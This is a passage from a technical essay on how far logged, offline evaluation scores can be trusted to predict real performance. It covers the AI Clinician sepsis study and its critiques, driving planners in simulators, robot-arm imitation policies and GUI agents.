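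The best-known medical example concerns *sepsis*, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors often give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of both. It used reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy with the best outcomes instead of copying people. Agreement with doctors was a poor test of the system because it was meant to improve on their choices.

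The researchers trained the system on records from one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods, assigned each period to one of 750 states based on the patient's measurements, and grouped the doses into 25 combinations. They scored survival as 100 and death as −100. They built 500 versions, estimated each version's score with weighted importance sampling, and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound.

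On data from the test hospitals, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. The death rate was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the AI Clinician recommended. Imperial College London, where several of the researchers worked, announced the results under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

A rough conversion to death rates suggests a benefit that would be extraordinary for a change in the doses of two treatments. In the test hospitals, 16.4 percent of patients died before discharge. If every outcome counted in full, a value of 84.5 would correspond to a death rate of about 8 percent. But the system counted later outcomes slightly less, which lowers the values. If this lowered both policies' values in the same proportion, 84.5 would correspond to almost no deaths.

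### What the estimates left out

Komorowski and two other members of the team had already helped to write a warning about such estimates, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). That paper tested a similar sepsis policy on records from the same Boston database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight. Those patients averaged 3.7 four-hour periods in intensive care, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment given throughout for only 167 patients.

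One weighted estimator rated a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others. The only patients whose care matched that policy were less ill and had needed neither treatment. Another estimate from a learned model of the patients put the trained policy's value at about 70, although saving every patient would have scored only about 50.

The link between matching doses and survival was also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found the lowest rates where the gap was smallest. A policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so if a policy mostly recommends small doses, the largest gaps occur in patients who were already likely to die.

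These tests came before the AI Clinician paper and concerned a different policy, so they don't prove that the paper's estimate was wrong. As precautions, Komorowski and colleagues excluded treatments that doctors had rarely used and avoided zero weights by evaluating a policy that follows the system's recommendation 99 percent of the time and takes other actions 1 percent of the time.

That adjustment has less effect than it seems to. If the 1 percent is split evenly among the other 24 treatments, a decision where the doctor departed from the recommendation has about 1/2,400 the weight of an equally common decision where the doctor followed it. Every patient then has some weight, but a few can still determine the result. This would show up in the effective sample size but not in a count of non-zero weights.

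Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, warn that in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions. They attribute this to hard cases dropping out of the calculation. If a patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it hardly affects the AI Clinician's score if the system would have chosen differently. Choosing the version with the highest score could therefore favour policies that depart from the doctors' choices in hard cases.

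Jeter and colleagues didn't have access to the original code, so they rebuilt the system. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for several hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. They used different patients and one-hour periods, so this doesn't show what the original would have recommended. But their objection to four-hour periods does apply to the original. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same period, the averaged record can look as if a patient with normal blood pressure received the drug.

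*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that other sepsis studies had found the no-drug result too, with the same methods that researchers used to justify their learned policies. The paper proposes that clinicians also examine the model's predictions of how individual patients will progress, which could expose an implausible recommendation that an average hides.

Testing the AI Clinician on records from 128 other hospitals reduced the risk that the chosen version had merely been lucky on the Boston data. But the test couldn't remove a bias shared by both sets of records, and doctors in both presumably gave more treatment to sicker patients. The estimate was also sensitive to how the researchers modelled the doctors' behaviour. When they repeated the calculation with 500 different behaviour models, the AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound for only 66.4 percent of them.

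Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system would need clinical trials. Their follow-up, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), gave more details of the method and said the system could make "useful recommendations towards optimal treatment decisions", a more modest claim than the original paper's title. But *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of whether clinicians accept such advice, said sepsis models had "immense potential" to reduce mortality, from around 13 percent to around 5 percent.

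*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) later examined how critical care physicians use the AI's advice. It scored their treatment choices for patient cases against expert ratings, and calculated how often they would have chosen the best-rated treatment if they had always followed the AI. This measures whether the advice leads to choices that experts approve of, but measuring whether it saves lives requires a live trial.

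### Intervals as a gate before deployment

A single estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so an assessor should ask for an interval. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method for computing a lower bound on a policy's performance at a chosen level of confidence. If the log contains too little relevant data, the bound is low and the policy fails the test. If the bound is still better than current practice, the log provides a reason for taking the policy further, without exposing anyone to it.

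The guarantee depends on how the analyst calculates the interval. Many studies, including the AI Clinician's, use the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the recorded runs and recalculates the estimate. The bootstrap needs less data than an exact bound, but it can't produce an outcome missing from the log. If none of the 52 matching runs in the earlier example ended in harm, no bootstrap sample would contain a harmful run. The interval for the harm rate would run from zero to zero, although the true rate could be as high as 6 percent.

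*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of formal guarantees, recommends that developers making such estimates measure coverage first. If coverage is poor, they should report an interval instead of claiming an improvement, and should not deploy the policy until more data are available. The advantage of this rule is that missing evidence counts against deployment.

Alves and colleagues use doubly robust estimates with bootstrap intervals to decide which policies are worth trying live. Their logs come mostly from randomised experiments, such as a retailer's test of different marketing emails. When actions are assigned at random, the analyst knows the probability of each action, and no hidden confounder can have influenced the choice. In simulated tests, the estimates correctly separated policies that adapt to the individual from fixed ones when people responded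 differently to the options. Each case involved only one decision, and Alves and colleagues describe the results as a way to screen policies, not a guarantee of how they will rank in use.

A nominal 95 percent interval may also contain the true value less than 95 percent of the time. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, 2022) found little work that directly tested the quality of such confidence values and created benchmarks for doing so. An assessor can check how often a method's earlier intervals contained the result when the policy was later run, preferably on similar tasks.

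An interval estimate is most trustworthy when runs are short, the log comes from a randomised experiment, and the effective sample size is large. If people chose the actions, someone who knows the job has to confirm that the log records the information they acted on. The analyst should also settle on the policy before looking at the test data, or correct for the number of versions tried.

Two further checks need no new data. The method should reproduce the known harm rate when applied to the human's own policy, and it should give an obviously bad policy a bad score. Sepsis estimates that favoured withholding all treatment failed the second check.

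Trustworthy intervals are easiest to obtain for agents that rarely depart from the recorded human decisions. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate only actions that doctors took often enough and policies similar to the doctors' own. They also suggest evaluating policies that offer doctors several reasonable treatments, because more of the recorded decisions then count toward the estimate. The software agent that closes each file in five decisions could meet these conditions, since even at 90 percent agreement per decision, it would match all five of the clerk's decisions in about 59 percent of files.

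Even then, by the 3/n rule, we would need an effective sample of about 300,000 harmless runs to show that fewer than one run in 100,000 ends in harm.

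## Comparing logged scores with driving performance

Researchers can check how far to trust a logged score (any score from open-loop evaluation) by comparing many driving models' scores with how well the same models drive. Nearly all of these studies use simulators because weak models would be dangerous on public roads.

The studies usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At −1 or 1, the models' two scores lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in driving that the line accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.7 the line accounts for about half.

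### Two early studies

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 variants of one steering model in the CARLA simulator. The variants differed in the number of layers, the training loss, the mix of camera images and the amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. The models only steered, while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. Each model then attempted 25 trips through a town with traffic.

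Among the half of the models with the lowest logged error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value, which accounts for 15 percent of the variation. Of two models with similar logged error, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its steering error in a turn was large but too brief to affect the average much.

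The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added test images from side cameras angled 30 degrees left and right. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, these showed the road roughly as a drifting car would see it. Changing the error measure also raised the correlation, to 0.65 when it checked only whether the model steered left, right or straight on, and to 0.64 when it counted errors that were large relative to the expert's steering angle.

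In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that logged scores and driving scores could move in opposite directions. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Its logged score measures how closely a planned path follows the human driver's path over eight seconds. Its driving score covers 15-second simulated drives and combines collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

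| Planner | Logged score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rule | 38 | 77 |
| Same rule, weaker acceleration | 48 | 54 |
| Small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| Improved rule-based planner | 42 | 92 |
| Improved planner with learned later path | 84 | 92 |

The last two rows show how a logged score can double without any change in driving. Dauner and colleagues kept the first two seconds of the rule-based planner's path and trained a network to make the remaining six more like a human's. The logged score counts all eight seconds, but the simulator's controller uses only the first two, and the car makes a new plan before it reaches the rest.

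### Eighty-two versions of one model

Aich and colleagues retested the measures that had done well in 2018, this time on harder roads. Their 82 models were all versions of TransFuser, a network that combines camera images with laser readings. The versions differed in image-processing network, sensors and length of training. To get a wider range of driving quality, the researchers also randomly switched off 10 to 30 percent of the network's units in some versions during the test.

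The models drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. A model's driving score was the share of the route it completed, reduced for collisions and other infractions. The left, right or straight measure now had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score, which accounts for 5 percent of the variation, and the relative-error measure had a correlation of 0.56. The distance between the endpoints of the planned path and the expert's path predicted the score better than either.

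Aich and colleagues suggest that the older measures looked good because the 2018 test was simple. The models and the outcome also differed, so the drop has no single clear cause. But the 0.65 from 2018 poorly predicted how the same measure would perform on other models and roads.

Their own measure gives more weight to logged errors at moments when the model is unsure:

weighted error = average of (uncertaintyᵞ × error)

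To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers ran the network several times on the same input with different units switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. The exponent γ sets how strongly this variation counts. The final measure, which combines several such errors, had a correlation of 0.69 with driving performance. When the researchers instead measured disagreement between separate networks, the correlation rose to 0.80.

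This is an improvement that needs only the log and the model. However, the researchers tuned how much each error counts, so an assessor should check the measure on models not used in the tuning. The measure also gives little weight to mistakes the model makes confidently. In tests with small remote-controlled vehicles, it correlated best with driving performance on short staged scenarios, but on longer outdoor routes the ordinary error in steering and speed control correlated better with the driving score.

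### Eight planners on two benchmarks

*NAVSIM* reports that its benchmark score, which combines measures such as collisions and progress, correlates better with driving performance in the nuPlan simulator than distance from the human's path does. This is partly by design, because the score is adapted from nuPlan's own driving score.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more independent comparison by searching published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA. They found eight planners with complete figures.

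| Planner | NAVSIM score | Progress | No collision | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

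The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the planners, was 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the driving score. Between distance from the human's path and the driving score, measured on a partly different set of seven planners, it was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected here because planners with larger errors should drive worse, but this one was too weak to distinguish from chance.

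Eight planners are very few. A standard approximation for the 95 percent interval around a correlation r from n models is:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Converting the ends of the interval back into correlations gives a range of about 0.53 to 0.98 around the estimate of 0.90. Even this range assumes that the eight planners are a random sample, but they are the ones whose developers published results on both benchmarks. Bench2Drive scores also vary by about five points when the same model repeats the test, and two pairs of neighbours in the driving ranking differ by less than that.

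Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with driving performance, compared with 0.45 for the collision measure. This gap depends heavily on SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but ranked fifth in driving performance. Without SafeDrive, the correlations rise to 0.89 for progress and 0.67 for the collision measure.

The comparison also favored progress over collisions as a predictor. The driving score starts from the share of the route completed, so it partly measures progress. The eight collision figures all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so they provide little variation to predict from. The result therefore doesn't show that collisions matter less than progress. Someone worried about crashes would want to repeat the comparison with crashes as the outcome.

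Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's drop on excessive caution, which they say incurs penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight scores reports slow driving separately and allows more time. Those penalties therefore can't explain the low score, although caution could still have left some routes unfinished.

### When the run outlasts the plan

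*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a score like NAVSIM's, based on a four-second plan, predicts performance on longer drives. The researchers scored a few planners on logged scenes, then let them drive from the same scenes for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The logged scores correlated with the driving scores for four-second drives, but the correlation fell sharply as the drives grew longer than the plan.

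Each of these correlations is very uncertain because it comes from only about five planners. By the formula above, even a correlation of 0.90 from five planners has an interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.99. The decline is still plausible, since compounding error would produce it.

A second experiment points to part of the cause. Many planners propose several paths and use a learned score to choose one. Zhao and colleagues compared this with using the benchmark's true score, which a planner wouldn't have on the road. Planners drove better with the true score, and the advantage grew once the drive lasted longer than four seconds. So the planners could often propose a better path than the one they chose.

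They also compared DiffusionDrive with its successor, DiffusionDriveV2, which had extra training to improve its logged score. The successor does better on NAVSIM, but in eight-second simulated drives it scored 29.8 out of 100, against 43.3 for the original. The simulator's artificial-looking images caused some of the planners' difficulty, but both versions were trained on the same kind of real images.

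### Turns that succeed only on logged frames

A total score can hide which part of driving goes wrong, so *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests one basic manoeuvre, a right-angled turn at a junction. It covers six released models and 269 turns from three simulators that recreate real streets from recorded drives. Four of the models also had results on NAVSIM's logged turns.

On 2,406 logged samples, these four models planned a successful turn 86 to 95 percent of the time. To succeed, a plan had to complete at least half of the human's change of direction within four seconds without colliding, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or running a red light. When the models had to drive the turns, they passed between 9 and 68 percent, although the rule was more lenient and did not count running a red light as a failure.

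| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The choice of simulator can reverse the conclusion about whether NAVSIM scores predict driving performance. For these four models, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and turns passed is 0.6 on HUGSIM, −0.2 on Odyssey and −0.8 on AlpaSim. Four models are too few to estimate any of these correlations reliably, but a study with only one simulator would not have shown that the simulators disagree. Models tended to do best on the simulator their developers had used, which explains some of the disagreement.

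The logged turns were easy for reasons that don't apply when a model drives. In about half of them, the car was already turning, so a model could just continue the turn. The navigation command gave the right direction 97 percent of the time. At the start of a turn, even a plan to go straight rarely left the road within four seconds.

Gao and colleagues also measured the errors of one model, garage, in both sets of situations. When they placed it in the human's recorded positions inside junctions, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human's path on 2 to 3 percent of frames. When it drove on from positions it had reached itself, its plan strayed that far on 12 percent of frames.

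### A few degrees at the junction

To find out what went wrong, Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds. For most models, between 23 and 41 percent of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, most cars that later failed pointed within two degrees of those that succeeded, and the difference appeared only inside the junction.

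The researchers then took turns that a model normally passed and directly rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction. The rotation caused failures in 3 of 17 turns for garage, 5 of 27 for a policy they had trained and 14 of 44 for WA-JEPA. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

They also tried to rescue failed turns by rotating each new plan to cancel the car's heading error. The typical correction was only one or two degrees, yet 36 of 71 failed turns then finished without incident. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued only 3, so the improvement depended on the direction of the correction and not just on disturbing the plan.

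These interventions give much stronger evidence about the cause than a correlation can. The harmful direction of rotation differed between models and depended partly on the simulator's controller, so the interventions don't reveal a single fault shared by every model. The rescue also relied on the human's path, so it can help diagnose the problem, but a car couldn't use it as a repair.

Gao and colleagues began with comma.ai's lane-keeping model, which wasn't designed for turns at junctions, and retrained 5 percent of its parameters. Training on human driving logs raised its pass rate on AlpaSim from 19 to 51 percent. They then let it drive in AlpaSim and trained it to return to the human driver's path from the positions it reached, which raised the rate to 76 percent. After both stages, it also passed 56 percent of turns on Odyssey and 47 percent on HUGSIM, where it had never trained.

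This policy succeeded on 84 percent of NAVSIM's logged turns, which placed it below all four released models in the table. But it passed more turns than any of them on AlpaSim and Odyssey.

Practice at recovering from artificial errors was less useful. The researchers pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy to steer back. The policy then handled 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a control trained for just as long without new data. On turns without a push, it did no better than the control on any simulator, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 percentage points fewer. It had learned to rely more on the navigation route, which can be metres from the correct lane. A test that only pushes the agent off course can therefore overstate how well it recovers from its own mistakes.

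### Failures that fell with training compute

The best evidence in favour of logged scores comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. As they increased training computation more than a hundredfold, adjusting model size and data to match, the loss on held-back logs fell steadily.

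They then gave the models a route to follow and let them drive in 30-second simulations, where some of the other road users could react. The number of failures also fell as training computation rose, roughly following:

failures = a × Cᵇ + K

C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that would remain no matter how much computation the company added. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that logged performance can be a good proxy for driving.

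In this study, a run failed if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so a failure wasn't necessarily dangerous. The failure count therefore partly measures similarity to the human, as the logged loss does, and a drop in total failures doesn't show how much collisions fell.

Each model proposed 128 paths, and a setting controlled how strongly it preferred those that made more progress. Before comparing the models, the researchers also tuned this setting in simulation until all of them were about equally assertive. This makes the comparison between model sizes fairer, but an engineer with only a log couldn't do this tuning.

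### Does it matter whether the models are related?

Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations between logged scores and driving performance because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives. Wang and colleagues turn this into a general rule that logged loss correlates with driving performance within one family of models but not across families. They credit the Waymo study with showing both the correlation within a family and the lack of one across families, but it tested only one family.

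Other results show that logged scores can predict driving poorly even among models with similar designs. The 45 steering models from 2018 shared a basic design, yet the correlation between squared error and their driving performance was only 0.39. Aich and colleagues' 82 models were all versions of TransFuser, and one measure's correlation with driving performance was only 0.22. DiffusionDriveV2 has a better logged score than its direct predecessor but drives worse.

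*iPad* (2025) ran an even narrower test on 20 saved checkpoints of one driving model. The overall logged score and the progress measure rose with driving performance on Bench2Drive, but the collision measures moved in the opposite direction. According to *iPad*, this is probably because other road users could not react in the logged test.

The second half is also doubtful, because the 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found comes from eight different designs. They used NAVSIM's combined score instead of a training loss, which may explain the better result. If so, the choice of measure matters more than whether the models are related.

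The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that logged loss can track driving performance when developers change only the scale of a method. In the 2018 and TransFuser studies, the researchers also changed things such as the cameras, the training loss or parts of the network, and any of these could affect recovery from mistakes without affecting agreement with the log. Even this claim has exceptions. When the 2018 team increased the training data from 5 to 25 hours, squared error rose in both test towns, while the share of completed trips rose from 60 to 76 percent in one town and fell from 8 to 4 percent in the other.

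More computation may have improved both scores in the Waymo result, which is a simpler explanation than one score predicting the other. The result can help a company decide whether to train a larger model, but an engineer can't use it to predict which of two equally large models will drive better.

### What to ask of a reported correlation

The *range of models* can change a correlation even if the measure is equally accurate for all of them. Suppose a logged score equals a model's true driving quality plus an unrelated error. If the true qualities have a standard deviation of s and the errors have one of e, then:

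correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

With e = 5 points, a varied set of models with s = 15 gives a correlation of 0.95. A group of similar models with s = 2.5 gives 0.45. Wang and colleagues' eight planners range from very weak to strong, and their rank correlation is 0.90, but it falls to 0.60 among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores. An assessor usually chooses between strong candidates, so the lower figure is more relevant, although five planners give only a rough estimate.

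Logged scores have to be compared with the driving outcome the assessor cares about. In the 2018 study, the average distance covered towards the destination had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions, so a logged score that tracks one may not track the other. An overall closed-loop score can also hide differences between systems. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 out of 1 overall, but WA-JEPA passes 68 percent of turns, compared with 51 percent for garage.

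The *length of run* should match the intended use. A correlation measured over four seconds is weak evidence about an hour of driving, and even the Waymo simulations lasted only 30 seconds. The assessor should also check whether other road users could react (see the section on simulation).

Lastly, a correlation reflects how planners rank, not how safe they are. If every planner's driving score dropped by 40 points, the correlation would stay the same. A logged score that ranked all eight planners perfectly would still have selected SparseDriveV2, which had the highest driving score but completed only 70 percent of its Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. To judge whether a planner is safe enough, the assessor needs its failure rate and the number of runs used to measure it. Even a planner that completed all 220 routes without an infraction could, by the 3/n rule, still fail on about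 1.4 percent of similar routes.

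## Comparing logged scores with performance in robot arms and software agents

The findings from driving mostly hold for robot arms and software agents. Researchers can compare logged scores with real attempts in these settings because a failed grasp or a wrong click usually does little harm.

Studies of robot arms use two logged scores. *Action error* is the distance between the policy's movements and the demonstrator's. *Validation loss* is the training objective, calculated on held-out demonstrations. The two can diverge for a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a movement. Its loss measures how well the network removes noise added to the demonstrations, while its action error measures the final movement.

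### Success that rises as the loss gets worse

Mandlekar and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2021 with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, known as the robomimic study. According to Cowling's summary in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), the saved version of a policy with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100 percent worse than the best-performing version.

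In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They built simulated tasks with scripted demonstrators that, somewhat like people, follow smooth, narrow paths, vary how they grasp an object, and occasionally make a mistake and recover. On two tasks, validation loss reached its minimum and then kept rising, but success generally didn't fall. Success was well below its final level when loss was lowest, so an engineer who chose a policy by its loss would have stopped training too early.

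Park and Levine also compared policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations with policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000. Training on more demonstrations lowered success by a small but statistically significant margin. Every demonstration came from the same distribution, so the drop can't be explained by a lack of variety in the extra data, which Codevilla and colleagues blamed for a similar result in driving.

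One possible explanation is that loss is the wrong measure. Action error tracked success better, but it levelled off after about 200,000 training steps while success kept rising, and it didn't fully explain why extra data hurt. Networks four times the size showed the same reversal, which is evidence against a second explanation, that the original networks were too small for the larger dataset. A third possibility is that a policy that has nearly memorised its demonstrations follows the closest one, which keeps it in familiar situations, though Park and Levine leave this open.

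Another of their experiments indirectly supports the third explanation. They gave several policies the same information but changed the scale of some inputs, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10. The policies had almost identical losses and action errors on demonstrations, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations, yet their success rates differed substantially. The difference was easier to see when the researchers compared each policy's actions with the scripted expert's in the situations that policy had reached. The tighter limit of Ross and colleagues uses this measure of error.

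### The arm that never moved

Cowling ran the comparison on a low-cost physical robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Four kinds of policy learned from between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and the resulting versions made 930 attempts in total. With 200 demonstrations, the ranking by action error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. The diffusion policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of its 110 attempts.

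Some of this reversal comes from the scoring. Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it carries out before planning again, which ranged from 24 to 100, and predictions further ahead have larger errors. But the success rate was low because the arm never left its rest position in 96 percent of the diffusion policy's attempts. That failure can't appear in a demonstration, because the demonstrator always moves the arm eventually. The log does contain the idle moments before the arm moves, and a policy that stays still matches the human perfectly on those.

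When Cowling cut the idle moments from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The room was also dimmer than during the recordings, and the original policy started more often in brighter light. The failure to start resembles the inertia problem in Codevilla and colleagues' simulated cars.

Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, both plan 50 steps at a time, so their errors are directly comparable.

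| After 200 demonstrations | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success, all attempts | 38% | 73% |
| Success once the arm had moved | 71% | 73% |

Action error predicted fairly well how these two policies performed once the arm was moving, but it did not predict that one of them would often fail to start moving.

Within each kind of policy, lower error was correlated with higher success, but mostly because more demonstrations improved both. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation disappeared.

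*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, by Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), reports a more favourable result from testing policies on three tasks with real two-armed robots, with 50 attempts per task. Action error on held-out demonstrations correlated with success across different network designs, while validation loss had no significant correlation. The policies mostly learned from the same 7,000 hours of data and planned the same number of steps, which may be why action error predicted success better than it did for Cowling. Even so, Allshire and colleagues say that such scores can't reliably predict success rates or reveal how a policy will fail. An engineer can also lower the action error without improving the robot, by running fewer refinement steps.

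Action error predicts success better when it is measured only at the moments that decide the outcome. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to mark these moments in each demonstration, such as a grasp or an insertion, and allowed for small differences in timing when scoring them. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which had the lowest error under the new score.

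The new score was less reliable on real robots when different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations. When the task was unplugging a cable in unfamiliar surroundings, policies with higher error tended to perform better. Huang and colleagues explain that a policy can score worse simply because its style differs from that of the person who recorded the test.

An average is also a poor guide to which tasks a policy can do. The policy in *CogWAM* (2026) completed 20 of 20 attempts at placing objects but only 5 of 20 at sorting blocks. *CogWAM* points out that action error can't show whether the robot will correct a mistake when it next plans or whether the mistake will lead to a failed grasp. The second outcome may be common. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into simulated arms. Wherever the direction was clear,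 the errors grew more often than they shrank.

### A diagnostic calibrated on earlier runs

Engineers often train robots on noisy readings of an object's position so that small camera errors won't throw the arm off. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) examined what this does to a policy, using two simulated tasks with 200 human demonstrations each. Demonstrators steer the arm towards the object, so in the log the arm's own position is a clue to where the object is. A policy trained on noisy readings relies more on that clue and less on the reading:

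α = V / (V + s²)

Here s is the typical size of the noise, and √V is the size of error in the clue that the policy is in effect tuned for. α is the strength of the policy's response to the reading, divided by that of a policy trained without noise. Malili measured α by shifting the object's reported position five millimetres each way in recorded moments and calculating how much the policy's movements changed.

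For diffusion policies that pick up a can, √V is about 7 millimetres. With 12 millimetres of noise, α is 49 / (49 + 144), or about 0.25, so an error in the reading has about a quarter of its usual effect on the arm.

A policy with a low α on the log may not be robust once it controls the arm. The arm's position then reflects only where the policy was already heading, so the policy treats its own behaviour as evidence, as Ortega and colleagues' model did with the two boxes. When Malili shifted the readings by a constant amount throughout a run, the aim of every policy trained on noise shifted by more than α implied.

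Among 16 diffusion policies, those with a lower α looked more robust on logged data but tended to succeed less often when they acted, even with perfect readings. The rank correlation between α and success was 0.93, compared with only 0.34 for a simpler kind of network.

Malili found the 0.93 correlation after seeing the results, then tested the relationship on new policies. For the can task, Malili drew a curve through the α and success rates of the earlier diffusion policies. Malili then trained policies at two new noise levels, measured their α on logged data, and recorded the predicted success rates before running the new policies.

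| Noise in training | α | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | | 88% |
| 9 mm (new) | 0.35 | 76% | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | | 65% |
| 18 mm (new) | 0.14 | 40% | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | | 22% |

α can succeed where an agreement score fails because it measures how a policy reacts to a change, and the policy still reacts in a similar way after it has left the human's situations. An agreement score measures only whether the output was right in those situations, where the arm's position is a good clue and ignoring the reading costs little. The calibration matters as much as the measurement. The curve comes from policies that had already acted, so their success rates include the effects of compounding errors and failed recoveries. Unlike Seo's push test, a curve like this can therefore give a probability of failure.

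How well the curve predicts success depends on how closely the new policy resembles the old ones. Both new noise levels lay between levels that Malili had already tested, on the same task and with the same kind of network. The amount of training noise predicted success as well as α did, so the test doesn't show that a low α causes failure. Someone assessing the first agent of its kind has no earlier runs to fit a curve to.

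### Matching clicks and completed tasks

A software agent that operates websites or phone apps receives a goal, such as booking a flight, and a picture of the screen. It then chooses where to click, what to type or which way to scroll. *Step matching* compares each choice with what a person did on the same screen. In the version *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes, a click counts as correct if it lands on the item the person clicked, and typed text has to match the person's text. This is open-loop evaluation, so the next screen always comes from the person's run.

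Mind2Web, a widely used log of this kind, stores parts of real websites and the steps people took to complete tasks on them. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47 percent had become impossible or had outdated recorded steps. They built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Human judges watched six agents attempt them, and the best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61 percent.

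Live tests can also be too easy. An agent that only typed a query into Google and opened a result solved 51 percent of a sample of tasks from WebVoyager, an older live test on which developers had reported success rates near 90 percent. Like the blind planners in driving, this agent showed how little of the intended skill the test required. It solved 22 percent of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web.

*WebCanvas* (2024) reported that models that scored competitively on recorded pages didn't always do well on live ones. For *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many of the same agents on both recorded and live tasks, on websites and on phones. GUI-Libra is also the name of a family of agents they trained themselves. The GPT models in the table used a separate model to locate the item to click.

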